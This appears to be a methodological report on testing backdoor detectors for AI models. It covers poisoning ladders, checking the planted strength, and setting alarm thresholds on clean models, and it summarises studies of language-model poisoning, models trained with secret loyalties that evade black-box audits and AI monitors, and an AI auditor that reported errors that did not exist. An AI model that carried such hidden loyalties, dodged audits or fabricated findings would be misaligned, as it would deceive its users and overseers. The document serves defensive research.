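One model with a strong plant is enough to check whether a test set-up works at all. An audit can fail because someone loaded the wrong model, read the activations from the wrong layer or cut off the prompts before the trigger. In the invented example, tool A misses a backdoor planted at 10% about once in 8,000 tests, so if it misses one, the most likely explanation is a fault in the set-up. Chemists call a sample used this way a positive control. The plant should have a strength at which the tool is known to work, because some tools have a hook, meaning they detect very strong plants less reliably, and could fail even if nothing is broken.

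Another reason to test at a single strength is that it takes less computing time. Huang and colleagues needed about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train one CLIP model. Training ten models at each of five strengths would take about 5,000 hours, not counting any clean models. A team still choosing between early versions of a detector may reasonably put off testing at several strengths.

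A test at one strength can also be enough for a final decision if the decision concerns only that strength. Suppose a company has found that an outside supplier poisoned 0.1% of the training data for some of its models, and it wants a tool to identify the affected models. A test at 0.1%, with the same kind of backdoor and enough separately trained models, measures the detection rate the company needs.

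Most auditors do not know a backdoor's strength in advance, and an attacker can choose it to avoid detection. If a test uses only one strength, the most informative choice is therefore the lowest poisoning rate that still produces a working backdoor, which Yang, Miller and Kesidis used in their main tests. A tool that detects backdoors at that rate will also detect stronger ones of the same kind, unless its detection rate falls at higher strengths.

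## Choosing what to vary and checking what was planted

To draw a detection curve, an experimenter needs a quantity to reduce and a way to check that the flaw in the model weakened with it. The quantity is usually the poisoning rate, but there are others, and different quantities affect different tools.

| Quantity to vary | What it changes in the model | Tools it should affect most | How to measure it |
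|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count | How well the model learns the planted behaviour | Tools that examine the finished model | Attack success rate on new inputs |
| Dilution with ordinary data (lower rate, same count) | Often very little | Tools that search the training data | Poisoned examples divided by all examples |
| Trigger salience | How distinctive the trigger's effect on the activations is | Tools that search for triggers or for odd items in data | Size, contrast or rarity of the trigger |
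| Frequency or intensity of a hidden objective | How the model behaves in everyday use | Tools that sample and judge replies | Share of replies above a cut-off, and the average score |
| Mix of clean and planted weights | The size of the change to the weights | Tools that compare weights or activations | Mixing fraction, then the behaviour itself |
| What the auditor is told | Nothing | Audits run by people or AI agents | A written list of the facts the auditor receives |

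A hidden objective with no trigger can be weak because it appears in few replies or because it affects each reply only slightly. Suppose an AI judge scores replies for flattery from 0 to 10. Model A scores 9 on one reply in ten and 0 on the rest, while model B scores 3 on every reply. Model B has the higher average, 3 against 0.9. But Sheshadri and colleagues measured the share of replies that score 5 or more, which is 10% for model A and zero for model B. An auditor who reads 50 replies has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one of model A's high-scoring replies and may notice nothing odd about model B. A tool that compares average scores with those of a clean model would detect model B more easily. The experimenter should therefore record both the share and the average.

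Concealment is a separate setting from frequency. Sheshadri and colleagues also varied how firmly their models resisted direct questioning. Training a model not to confess can make its flaw harder to find without making it rarer, so if a test changes concealment and frequency together, researchers cannot tell which one lowered the detection rate.

Mixing weights is the cheapest way to get many strengths, because it needs no further training. If a is a number between 0 and 1, each weight of the mixed model is

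w(a) = (1 − a) × w_clean + a × w_planted.

The clean and planted models must come from the same starting point, because averaging two unrelated networks usually doesn't work. At a = 0.5, the weights differ from the clean model's by half as much as the planted model's do, which may be enough for a tool that compares weights to detect. But the behaviour may not shrink in the same proportion, and may have vanished. The mixed models are not replicates, because they all come from one pair of training runs, and an attacker who poisons data would not produce them. They are more useful for a quick first look than for stating a detection limit.

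### Poison count and poisoning rate

A poisoning rate of 1% can mean 100 examples in 10,000 or 10,000 in a million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the count matters much more than the rate for the backdoors they planted. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. They trained 72 models in all, using three seeds for each combination of settings. To test the models, they appended the trigger to 300 new passages and measured how much the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's continuation rose. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output.

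With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the poisoning rate differed 22-fold with no clear difference in effect. The attack failed with 100 documents. Finetuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger produced the same pattern. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate at a given poison count.

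The arrangement of the poison also had some effect. A model updates its weights after each batch of training examples. When Souly and colleagues packed the poison densely into batches, the attack needed more poisoned examples, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. Later training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. An experimenter should therefore spread the poison evenly and keep the arrangement the same at every strength.

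Most experimenters keep the dataset size fixed and change the number of poisoned examples, so the number and the poisoning rate rise together and either could explain a change in detection. Varying the dataset size as well separates the two, as in this example, where each cell gives the poisoning rate.

| | 10,000 examples in total | 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 poisoned | 1% | 0.1% |
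| 1,000 poisoned | 10% | 1% |

Two of the four models have a poisoning rate of 1%, but the one with 1,000 poisoned examples probably has the stronger backdoor. If what a model learns depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their rate, a tool that examines the finished model should do about equally well on both models in the same row. A tool that searches the dataset should do worse on the right-hand model, because the same poisoned examples are ten times rarer there. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more poisoned examples.

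For image classifiers, the share of poison within a single class can determine whether a method detects it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested two standard methods of finding poisoned pictures in training data. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups according to the model's activations and flags the smaller group only if it makes up at most 35% of the class. The spectral method ranks the pictures in a class by how far their activations lie along the direction in which the class's activations vary most. One of the datasets was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes. Each figure in the table is an average over five seeds.

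| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Poisoned pictures found by clustering | AUC of the spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| 1% | 91.7% | 92% | 0.934 |
| 5% | 96.5% | 96% | 0.811 |
| 10% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.545 |

At a rate of 5%, 2,500 poisoned pictures join the 5,000 genuine ones in the target class and make up a third of it, just under the 35% limit. At 10%, they make up half of the class. At that rate, clustering flagged no pictures in any of the five runs, and the spectral method did little better than chance. A reader given only the overall rate couldn't tell that detection failed because poisoned pictures made up so much of the target class.

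### Nominal and delivered strength

The attack success rates in that table show that a failed planting can't explain the collapse at 10%. The backdoor worked on 97.2% of new pictures with the trigger, so the detectors missed a real flaw.

Setting a nominal strength does not guarantee that a model learns the planted signal. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) used two attacks in which the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the target class, one attack succeeded 48% of the time and the other less than 2%. They had to poison half of the class to use these attacks in their main tests. The poisoning rates for these attacks are shares of the target class, so in a dataset with ten equal classes, a 10% rate poisons only 1% of the whole dataset.

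The remedy is to measure the planted behaviour directly, using knowledge of the trigger that the tool does not get:

1. Write test inputs that do not appear in the training data but resemble the inputs the tool will use.
2. Run the planted model on them with and without the trigger, and run a clean model on them with the trigger.
3. Count how often each model shows the planted behaviour. If an AI judge does the counting, have a person check a sample of its decisions.
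4. Report the planted model's rate next to the clean model's, separately for each seed.
5. Finish all of this before running the tool.

The clean model's rate is rarely zero. Tamang's clean CIFAR-10 models put 3.9% of pictures with the trigger in the target class through ordinary mistakes. It matters that the planting is checked before the tool is run, because an experimenter who has already seen the tool miss a model may be too quick to decide that the planting failed. If it did fail, the model still belongs on a curve plotted against nominal strength, and it belongs near zero on a curve plotted against delivered strength.

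Experimenters must check the planted signal in the finished model. In tests by Souly and colleagues, backdoors planted in the first stage of training did not survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. An experimenter who measured such a backdoor before the later training and ran the tool afterward would blame the tool for missing something that was no longer there.

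*HalluProbe* is a good example of how to report the result, because it plots detection and attack success against the same poisoning rates. Its detector uses a side effect of poisoning. A model trained on poisoned pictures whose captions wrongly mention a dog becomes a little more likely to mention dogs even without the trigger. The detector gives the model 100 clean pictures, blurs them with noise so that the model relies less on the image, and exaggerates the resulting change in its word choices. It then collects the words that appear in the resulting descriptions but not in descriptions produced by a method that suppresses invented details. Because a backdoored model keeps inventing dogs where a clean one invents many different things, the detector raises an alarm if the most common invented word leads the second most common by more than 2.3 percentage points.

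As the poisoning rate increased, the share of backdoored models the detector caught rose quickly and neared its maximum before the attack success rate peaked. The detector can therefore catch at least some backdoors that do not work at full strength.

The attack success rate is still an imperfect guide to how visible a backdoor is to a particular tool. *HalluProbe* also describes a model with three target words. The backdoor for "dog" succeeded most often, but "cat" stood out most in the detector's word counts, and the researchers could not explain why. In their main tests, the detector caught 23 of 24 models for the combination of model and attack with the lowest average success rate (87.6%), and 21 for the one with the highest (97.1%). The difference could easily be chance, but these results give no sign that a higher success rate made detection easier within that range.

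Changing the planted strength can also change a tool's false-positive rate. *ConfGuard* (2025) describes a detector that flags unusually confident output from a language model. Its detection rate rose with the poisoning rate and approached 100% when 15% of the examples were poisoned, but its false-positive rate on clean inputs to the same models first rose and then fell. The researchers suspect that the model became more confident on clean inputs as it learned to tell the clean task from the poisoned one, and less confident once too few clean examples remained. The false-positive rate therefore needs measuring at each strength too, because part of an apparent gain in detection can come from the detector flagging more inputs of every kind.

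### A sweep that barely changed the behaviour

A planted signal's delivered strength can differ widely from its nominal strength, as *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows in a test of auditing tools. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, its principal. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of the chat model Qwen-2.5-Instruct to encourage extreme, harmful acts in support of one politician, but only when a user was already inclined that way. The models otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants.

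For the graded part of the study, the researchers trained three models with 7 billion parameters, in which poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data. They kept the number of times each model trained on a poisoned conversation at about 48,000. To halve the fraction, they added enough ordinary conversations to roughly double the total data. They then measured the activation rate, the counterpart of the attack success rate, on 200 new conversations that should have set off the loyalty.

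They also tested whether an AI monitor could find the poison in the training data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated 100 random transcripts from each dataset for how concerning they were. In the table, flagged transcripts are those that got the top rating, 5 out of 5. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned transcripts that the monitor flagged.

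| Poison fraction | Activation rate (95% interval) | Flagged | Flagged and poisoned | Precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% (55–68%) | 7 | 5 | 71% | 40% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% (58–71%) | 5 | 3 | 60% | 48% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% (49–62%) | 3 | 1 | 33% | 32% |

The poison fraction fell by a factor of four, but the activation rate showed no clear trend and was highest in the middle model. One would expect this from Souly and colleagues' results, since the number of exposures did not change. If a tool had done equally well on all three models, that would have shown that it works when the poison is diluted, but not that it can find a weak loyalty, because none of the three loyalties was much weaker than the others.

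The activation rates may be somewhat too high. An AI judge decided which conversations showed the loyalty, and the researchers agreed with 12 of the 14 positive decisions they checked on conversations of this kind.

The monitor's precision fell from 71% to 33%, but the recall estimates do not suggest that it got worse at recognising poison. They divide the number of poisoned transcripts flagged by the number expected in a random sample of 100, which is 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125. The last estimate rests on a single poisoned transcript, so these figures are rough. In each sample the monitor also flagged two ordinary transcripts, about 2% of them.

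Precision falls with dilution even if the monitor works exactly as well as before. If f is the poison fraction, r the recall and q the share of ordinary transcripts that the monitor flags, then

precision = f × r / (f × r + (1 − f) × q).

Pooling the three samples gives r = 41% and q = 2.2%. With those values held constant, the formula gives precisions of 73%, 56% and 38% at the three fractions, close to what Lamerton and Roger observed. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, precision would be about 2%, so a reviewer would read about 50 flagged transcripts for each poisoned one.

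Lamerton and Roger point out that a single poisoned transcript is enough to start an investigation. By that standard, the relevant measure is the chance that the monitor flags at least one. With a recall of 41% and a sample of 100 transcripts, that chance is over 99% at the highest poisoned fraction, 93% at the middle one and 72% at the lowest. Sampling about 230 transcripts would raise the 72% to 95%. These figures assume that a person reads every flagged transcript and recognises the poisoned ones.

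### What the auditor knows

The same study graded the auditor's knowledge in five levels. It used five black-box techniques, which rely only on the model's text, including asking the model outright and prefilling its reply. Each technique produced 30 replies at each level, or 150 per model. The main models in the table have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They were trained on the original mix, about 65% of which was poisoned, and had activation rates of about 70%. The table's percentages are the share of replies that revealed the loyalty.

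| Level | What the auditor knows | Main models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion) | Diluted models (12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus what activates the loyalty | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 4.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% | 0.7%, 0.7%, 0% |
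| 5 | Both the activation condition and the principal | 4.7%, 13.3%, 16.7% | 4.0%, 2.0%, 0.7% |

The original Qwen models produced no such replies at any level. Knowing what activates the loyalty did not help on its own, although zero in 150 replies is compatible with a low true rate. Knowing the principal's name helped, and at level 5 the loyalty showed in six, three and one of the 150 replies from the three diluted models. These counts fall with the poison fraction but are too small to establish a trend.

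Any statement of a detection limit should therefore include how much the auditor already knew. A technique that works only at level 5 can confirm a suspicion, but few auditors of a real model would start with that much information. Lamerton and Roger describe level 5 as verification.

The researchers also used Petri, an AI agent that holds whole conversations with the model under test, and ran 20 audits per model at each level. The loyalty appeared in three of the 20 audits of the 6.25% model at level 5, and in none of the other 297 audits of the diluted models. The same models had shown the loyalty in 55% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations, but Petri's conversations mostly failed to trigger it, even when the agent had information about what should do so. The activation rate in the researchers' conversations was therefore a poor measure of how strong the behaviour was in Petri's.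 Measuring the rate again on conversations written in Petri's style would help to show whether an audit failed because the auditor was weak or because the behaviour was too narrow to appear in its conversations.

Dilution also moved the models further from the original Qwen model. On ordinary conversations, the diluted models' word probabilities had shifted about five times as much as those of the main model of the same size. A tool that compares a suspect model with its original might therefore flag the diluted models more easily, for reasons unrelated to the loyalty. To rule this out, an experimenter can train a clean model on the same ordinary conversations and use it as the blank.

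### How much the planted item stands out

Two planted items can be equally common but differ in how easy they are to find. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Auditors Fabricate* by planting three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typing error, a reversal of meaning such as "robust" changed to "fragile", and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of these papers.

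In the 12 papers that the model received one at a time or in small batches, it found 9 of the 12 absurd phrases, 6 of the 12 typing errors and 6 of the 12 reversals. The researchers conclude that the model most often misses the most plausible errors. It did find fewer reversals than absurd phrases, as one would expect, but it found just as many reversals as typing errors. If the model were equally good at finding absurd phrases and reversals, a gap of three or more in either direction would still occur by chance about 40% of the time. "Dolphin choir" also made up 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in the scored papers, so a model that had noticed it once could have looked for it again.

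Batch size had a much larger effect. When the researchers submitted 48 papers in batches of eight, the model found only 4 of 144 errors and reported others that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, so it may have failed to open some of them. The study covers one model and one run of each test. It is stronger evidence for holding the auditor's workload constant than for any particular effect of salience.

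Salience depends on the tool as well as on the item. The detector in *PiDAn* looks for two distinct groups in the activations of a class. *PiDAn* enlarged a square trigger on pictures of traffic signs from 3 by 3 pixels to 7 by 7, which makes its area more than five times as large. A person would notice the larger square more easily, but the detector's anomaly index varied between 10 and 15 with no trend, far above the alarm threshold of 3. Trigger size is more likely to affect a detector such as Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the smallest pattern able to fool the classifier. An experimenter who grades salience should check that the chosen measure affects the tool's results, or else describe the experiment as a test across several triggers rather than a detection curve.

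### Building the ladder

The set of strengths in a graded test is often called a ladder. Its lowest rung should be zero, meaning clean models, and the rungs above zero should rise by a constant ratio rather than a constant amount. A ladder of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% leaves everything below 2% untested, although many backdoors already work there. Covering 0.01% to 10% takes seven rungs if each is about 3.2 times the one below, or eleven if each is twice the one below.

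The weakest signal in a series can also be too strong. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the backdoors succeeded at least 97% of the time at every poisoning rate and on every type of model tested. Such a series would be a poor basis for plotting detection against delivered strength, because delivered strength barely varies. Measuring attack success on one or two models at each level before training the rest would reveal the problem.

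Here is how a first sweep might turn out, with invented figures, a dataset of 10,000 examples and three seeds per rung.

| Poison count | Average attack success rate | Models the tool flags, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 0 |
| 30 | 20% | 0 |
| 100 | 92% | 1 |
| 300 | 99% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3 |

Detection changes between 30 and 300 poisoned examples, so the second round should focus on that range. The experimenter might add rungs at 55 and 170 and train 20 models on each of the five rungs from 30 to 300. Extra seeds help most where the tool finds about half of the models. There, the standard error of the measured detection rate is 29 percentage points with three models and 11 with 20. Training more models on 10 poisoned examples would add little, because hardly any backdoor forms at that count. The rung at 1,000 stays in the ladder to check for a hook. The clean models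 also need more than three seeds, because they set the alarm threshold.

Some backdoors form so abruptly that the whole transition falls between two rungs. Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase for comparison with the secret loyalty they planted. Its activation rate jumped between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. On a ladder that doubles at each step, the rung at 512 would show almost no backdoor and the rung at 1,024 a complete one. Adding rungs at about 609, 724 and 861 would sample the transition. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also uses closely spaced poison counts around the point where the backdoor forms.

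The fixed-phrase backdoor also misfired on inputs without the trigger, at a rate that peaked at 21% at around 1,024 examples and fell to 1% by 16,000. An auditor who does not know the trigger could therefore find the backdoor more easily at 1,024 examples than at 16,000. The attack success rate would not reflect this difference because it counts only inputs with the trigger. The experimenter should therefore record the misfire rate on every rung too.

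## Setting the alarm threshold on clean models

Experimenters use the clean models to set the alarm threshold, and the detection rate at every signal strength depends on that threshold. With the threshold at 0.282, the invented tool that gives each model a suspicion score catches 89% of the models with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.20, the clean models' average score, raises that to 99%, but the tool then also flags about half of the clean models. With the threshold at zero, it flags every model, backdoored or clean. An experimenter who has no clean models cannot tell which of these cases applies, and so has no detection limit to report.

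### From clean models to a threshold

1. List the innocent ways in which the models that the tool will later judge may differ, such as their training data and settings.
2. Train clean models that differ in the same ways, each with its own seed.
3. If the tool needs clean models to work, set some aside for that purpose and use others for the threshold.
4. Score the clean models exactly as you will score the planted ones, with the same prompts, software and hardware.
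5. Choose a false-positive rate, calculate the threshold from the clean scores and write it down.
6. Only then score the planted models.

Collecting published finetuned models is cheaper than training new ones, but nobody can be sure that the published models are clean. A hidden flaw in one could raise the threshold and make the tool look less sensitive than it is.

The hardware in step 4 matters more than one would expect. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le et al., 2026) compared models by which of their internal features are active together. Running the same model on a different type of graphics processor changed this measurement by about as much as retraining the model with a new seed. At first, the effect of DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, seemed to grow with more training. None of four runs fell outside the normal range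 after 12 training steps, two did after 29, and all four did after 60. When the researchers repeated the measurements on one type of processor, three runs fell outside the range after 12 steps, one after 29 and three after 60, and they withdrew the claim.

If a person or an AI judge does the scoring, the clean models should be unlabeled and mixed in with the planted ones. In the malaria study *Limit of blank and limit of detection of Plasmodium falciparum*, for example, someone outside the experiment shuffled parasite-free slides among slides with few parasites and hid the original numbers under new codes before the microscopists read the slides.

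### The normal-theory rule and the ranking rule

The normal-theory rule puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean of the clean scores, as in the formula for the limit of blank. It gives a 5% false-positive rate if the scores follow a bell curve and the experimenter knows its mean and standard deviation exactly. With only a few clean models, both are rough estimates. Four clean models give an average false-positive rate of about 12%, even if the scores follow a perfect bell curve. The corrected rule is

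threshold = mean + t × SD × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of clean models and t comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. For a 5% rate, t × √(1 + 1/n) is 2.63 with four models and 1.69 with 60. If the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.05, the threshold is 0.332 with four models and 0.284 with 60.

Correcting for sample size does not help if the scores do not follow a bell curve. Suppose that 54 clean models score close to 0.20 and six others, finetuned on harmless but unusual data, score close to 0.40. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.02, the overall mean is 0.22 and the overall standard deviation is about 0.063. The rule gives a threshold of 0.324, and the tool flags all six unusual models, a false-positive rate of 10%. With long-tailed scores, the false-positive rate exceeds its target by a larger factor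 at stricter settings. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on the right, a threshold meant to give 5% false positives gives 7%, one meant to give 1% gives 3.6%, and one meant to give 0.1% gives 1.7%.

The ranking rule makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The experimenter sorts the clean scores from lowest to highest and takes the score at position

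0.95 × n + 0.5.

With 60 clean models, the threshold's position is 0.95 × 60 + 0.5 = 57.5, halfway between the 57th and 58th scores. Three of the 60 models, or 5%, score above it. In the example with two groups, position 57.5 falls among the six unusual models, so the threshold is about 0.40 and the tool flags only about half of them.

This rule needs at least ten models, because with fewer, the position it gives is higher than the number of models. For a 1% false-positive rate, the position is 0.99 × n + 0.5, which requires at least 50 models. A 0.1% rate requires at least 500.

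Tied scores are another problem. In *Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested 60 blanks for a protein that damaged nerve cells release. The 34 highest readings were all 0.00, so the threshold was also 0.00. None of the blanks is a false positive if only readings above the threshold count as detections, but 34 of them (57%) are if readings equal to it also count. An AI tool that counts suspicious replies will give many clean models a score of zero, so its threshold means little unless the experimenter also states whether a score equal to it counts as a detection.

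Both rules depend on the experimenter keeping blanks with extreme readings. *Monitoring of SARS-CoV-2 antibodies using dried blood spot for at-home collection* measured 96 blanks with each of two batches of reagent, left out two extreme readings per batch and applied the normal-theory rule to the other 94. If 5% of those 94 lie above the threshold, including the two outliers raises the false-positive rate to 7%. An experimenter can fairly discard a clean model if its training run crashed or loaded the wrong data, but not just because it scored high, since that score may be the only sign of the false alarms that the tool will raise in use.

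### How many clean models

Suppose that the experimenter has fixed the threshold, runs the tool on n new clean models and sees no alarms. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The same bound applies if the experimenter sets the threshold at the highest of n clean scores. The chance that one further clean model scores above the threshold is 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score.

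| Clean models, none above the threshold | False-positive rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance that the next clean model beats the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | 53% | 20% |
| 6 | 39% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 19 | 15% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* uses four clean models. If none of them sets off an alarm, the tool's false-positive rate could therefore still be as high as 53%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 clean models with no alarms, or 93 with one alarm.

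The last column shows why some researchers ask for only 19. If many experimenters each set a threshold at the highest of 19 clean scores, their false-positive rates will average 5%. Some of those rates will be higher, though, and any one experimenter can only be confident of a rate below 15%. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for comparisons between models. Suppose that k retrained models are each farther from the original model than any two of them are from each other. This can happen by chance with a probability of up to 1/(k + 1), however wide the gap, even if the original is no different from one more retrained model. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 19 retrained models, and the researchers trained 20.

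A threshold set by the ranking rule is less certain than it appears in the table, because it lies below the top scores. With 60 clean models and the threshold at position 57.5, the experimenter can be 95% confident only that the true false-positive rate is below about 12%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the experimenter can instead use the highest of 59 scores, which raises the threshold and therefore the detection limit.

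The same 59 clean models can be used for every planted strength and every tool in a comparison, so it is reasonable to train many more of them than the three or four models needed at each strength. Training that many adapters takes little compute. A model like CLIP takes about 100 hours of processor time, so 59 clean models would take 5,900 hours, and most experimenters will have to accept fewer and report the wider bound.

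### Variety among clean models

These calculations assume that the clean models are a random sample of the innocent models the tool will be used on. Sixty models that differ only in their seeds represent only one training recipe. If real targets also differ in learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), data order or harmless finetuning, the clean models must differ in those ways too.

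A detector that uses only a model's weights shows what happens otherwise. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, planted backdoors that made small language models agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. The detector subtracts the weights of a trusted finetuned model from those of the suspect model. It then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and a token from the trigger should stand out.

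These raw scores were nearly useless because two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore compared clean models in pairs and expressed each token's score as the number of standard deviations above its average for those pairs. In three cases where Khilar tried both versions, a trigger token ranked first in all three with the standardised scores and in none with the raw scores.

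The detector uses the highest standardised score to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the threshold at the highest value from clean models that had not been used as the trusted reference or in the pairs. The threshold needs separate models because those that helped define what is normal will look more normal than new ones.

The detector raised no false alarms while all the models shared one training recipe, but it then flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. A low learning rate leaves a model's weights closer to their starting point, so subtracting the reference probably left mostly the reference's own changes, which look unlike the difference between two ordinary clean models. Khilar then rescaled each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before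 subtracting. With this change, the detector flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged all 50 backdoored models in the same test.

The remedy makes sense, but zero alarms in six is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 39%. A new batch of clean models trained with other learning rates would test the remedy better than the batch that exposed the problem. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the other base models, the threshold was set from a single clean model, so the next clean model has an even chance of exceeding it. The lowest-scoring backdoored Qwen model scored only 1.34 times that threshold. Khilar also found that the highest scores of two clean models at the same place in a network could differ by a factor of two or three.

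A simpler remedy is to add the models with the low learning rate to the clean set, which here would have raised the threshold by about 6%. The weakest working backdoor in Khilar's main test model scored 2.2 times the threshold, so the increase would probably not have caused any missed detections in that model. In general, though, every unusual clean model can raise the threshold and the detection limit with it, and including training recipes that nobody uses will make the tool look worse than it is. A report of the detection limit should therefore state the range of recipes used.

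If the clean models fall into a few distinct batches, the experimenter can calculate a threshold for each batch and use the highest. Medical laboratories do the same with batches of reagent. *Analytical measuring interval, linearity, and precision of serology assays* ranked 30 blanks for each of two batches, took the 29th reading from each and used the larger. If the batches are pooled instead, a large batch of ordinary models can keep the threshold too low for a small batch whose clean models set off the tool every time.

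Many harmlessly finetuned models have learned a fixed response to a fixed phrase, such as a company's greeting. If the clean set includes no such model, a test of a backdoor detector cannot show whether it reacts to backdoors or to every unusual phrase. Khilar's backdoored models had also learned decoy phrases, which shared a word with the trigger but led to honest answers. A model trained only on the decoys would make a good blank.

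A blank can also be too easy a test. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a tool for finding features that finetuning has strengthened. As a blank, its developers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every feature scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where about 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally. This shows that the tool does not report false differences between identical models, but an auditor compares models that have had different training. A harder blank would compare a model with a harmlessly finetuned version of it. The developers also report a 0% "method-level" false-positive rate, but this is a miss rate, because it counts how often the tool found nothing relevant in ten models that all had a planted behaviour.

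### Distances between clean models

Retraining with a new seed can change a model substantially. Chen and colleagues compared the 10,000 strongest links between features in Qwen3-1.7B before and after a short finetuning, on a scale from 0 (identical lists) to 1 (no links in common). The finetuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original. Finetuned models that differed only in their seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 from each other, more than half as far. On Llama-3.1-8B, the distances were 0.044 to 0.045 from the original and 0.022 to 0.026 between seeds.

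The size of this effect depends on what the tool measures. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared adapters trained with 15 different seeds to predict brain activity. The weight changes from any two seeds were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation), but the changes in the adapters' predictions had a correlation of 0.934. These adapters would score as very different on a tool that measures the distance between weights but nearly the same on one that measures predictions, so each tool needs its own clean scores.

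### Emergent misalignment at graded doses

Distances cause problems in tests of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, starts to misbehave on other subjects too. In a small exploratory experiment in 2026, the experimenter trained adapters for Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad, and compared them with a clean adapter trained only on good advice. The experimenter gave the models the same prompts and measured the cosine distance between the clean adapter's activations in layer 12 and those of each adapter trained on bad advice. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way.

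At a dose of 5%, this drift had reached 28% of its full-dose value, and at 10% it had reached 45%. AI judges who read the models' answers to about 400 open-ended questions saw little misbehaviour below the full dose. The experimenter then had an AI agent rewrite the questions over many rounds to bring out misbehaviour at lower doses. Questions with fixed choices, higher stakes and wording that gave the model room to relax its standards worked best. With these, the judges began to see misalignment at 50%. An older set of questions about deception worked even better on the larger model. The experimenter concluded that poisoning can be detected in activations at far lower doses than in behaviour.

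Cosine distance is never negative, and two clean adapters trained with different seeds would also lie some distance apart. The blank is that distance rather than zero. The experimenter compared every poisoned adapter with an adapter trained on good advice, but did not report the distance between two clean adapters. The 28% drift at the 5% dose therefore combines the effect of the bad advice with the ordinary effect of retraining, in unknown proportions. Distance from the clean adapter also gives no direction, so the figure does not support the experimenter's description of the adapter as having moved 28% of the way towards the fully poisoned one.

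The table shows what three invented sets of clean adapters would imply. All figures are percentages of the drift at full dose, and the thresholds are calculated with the normal-theory rule.

| Drift between clean adapters: mean (SD) | Alarm threshold | 5% dose (drift 28%) | 10% dose (drift 45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (2%) | 8% | Alarm | Alarm |
| 20% (6%) | 30% | No alarm | Alarm |
| 35% (8%) | 48% | No alarm | No alarm |

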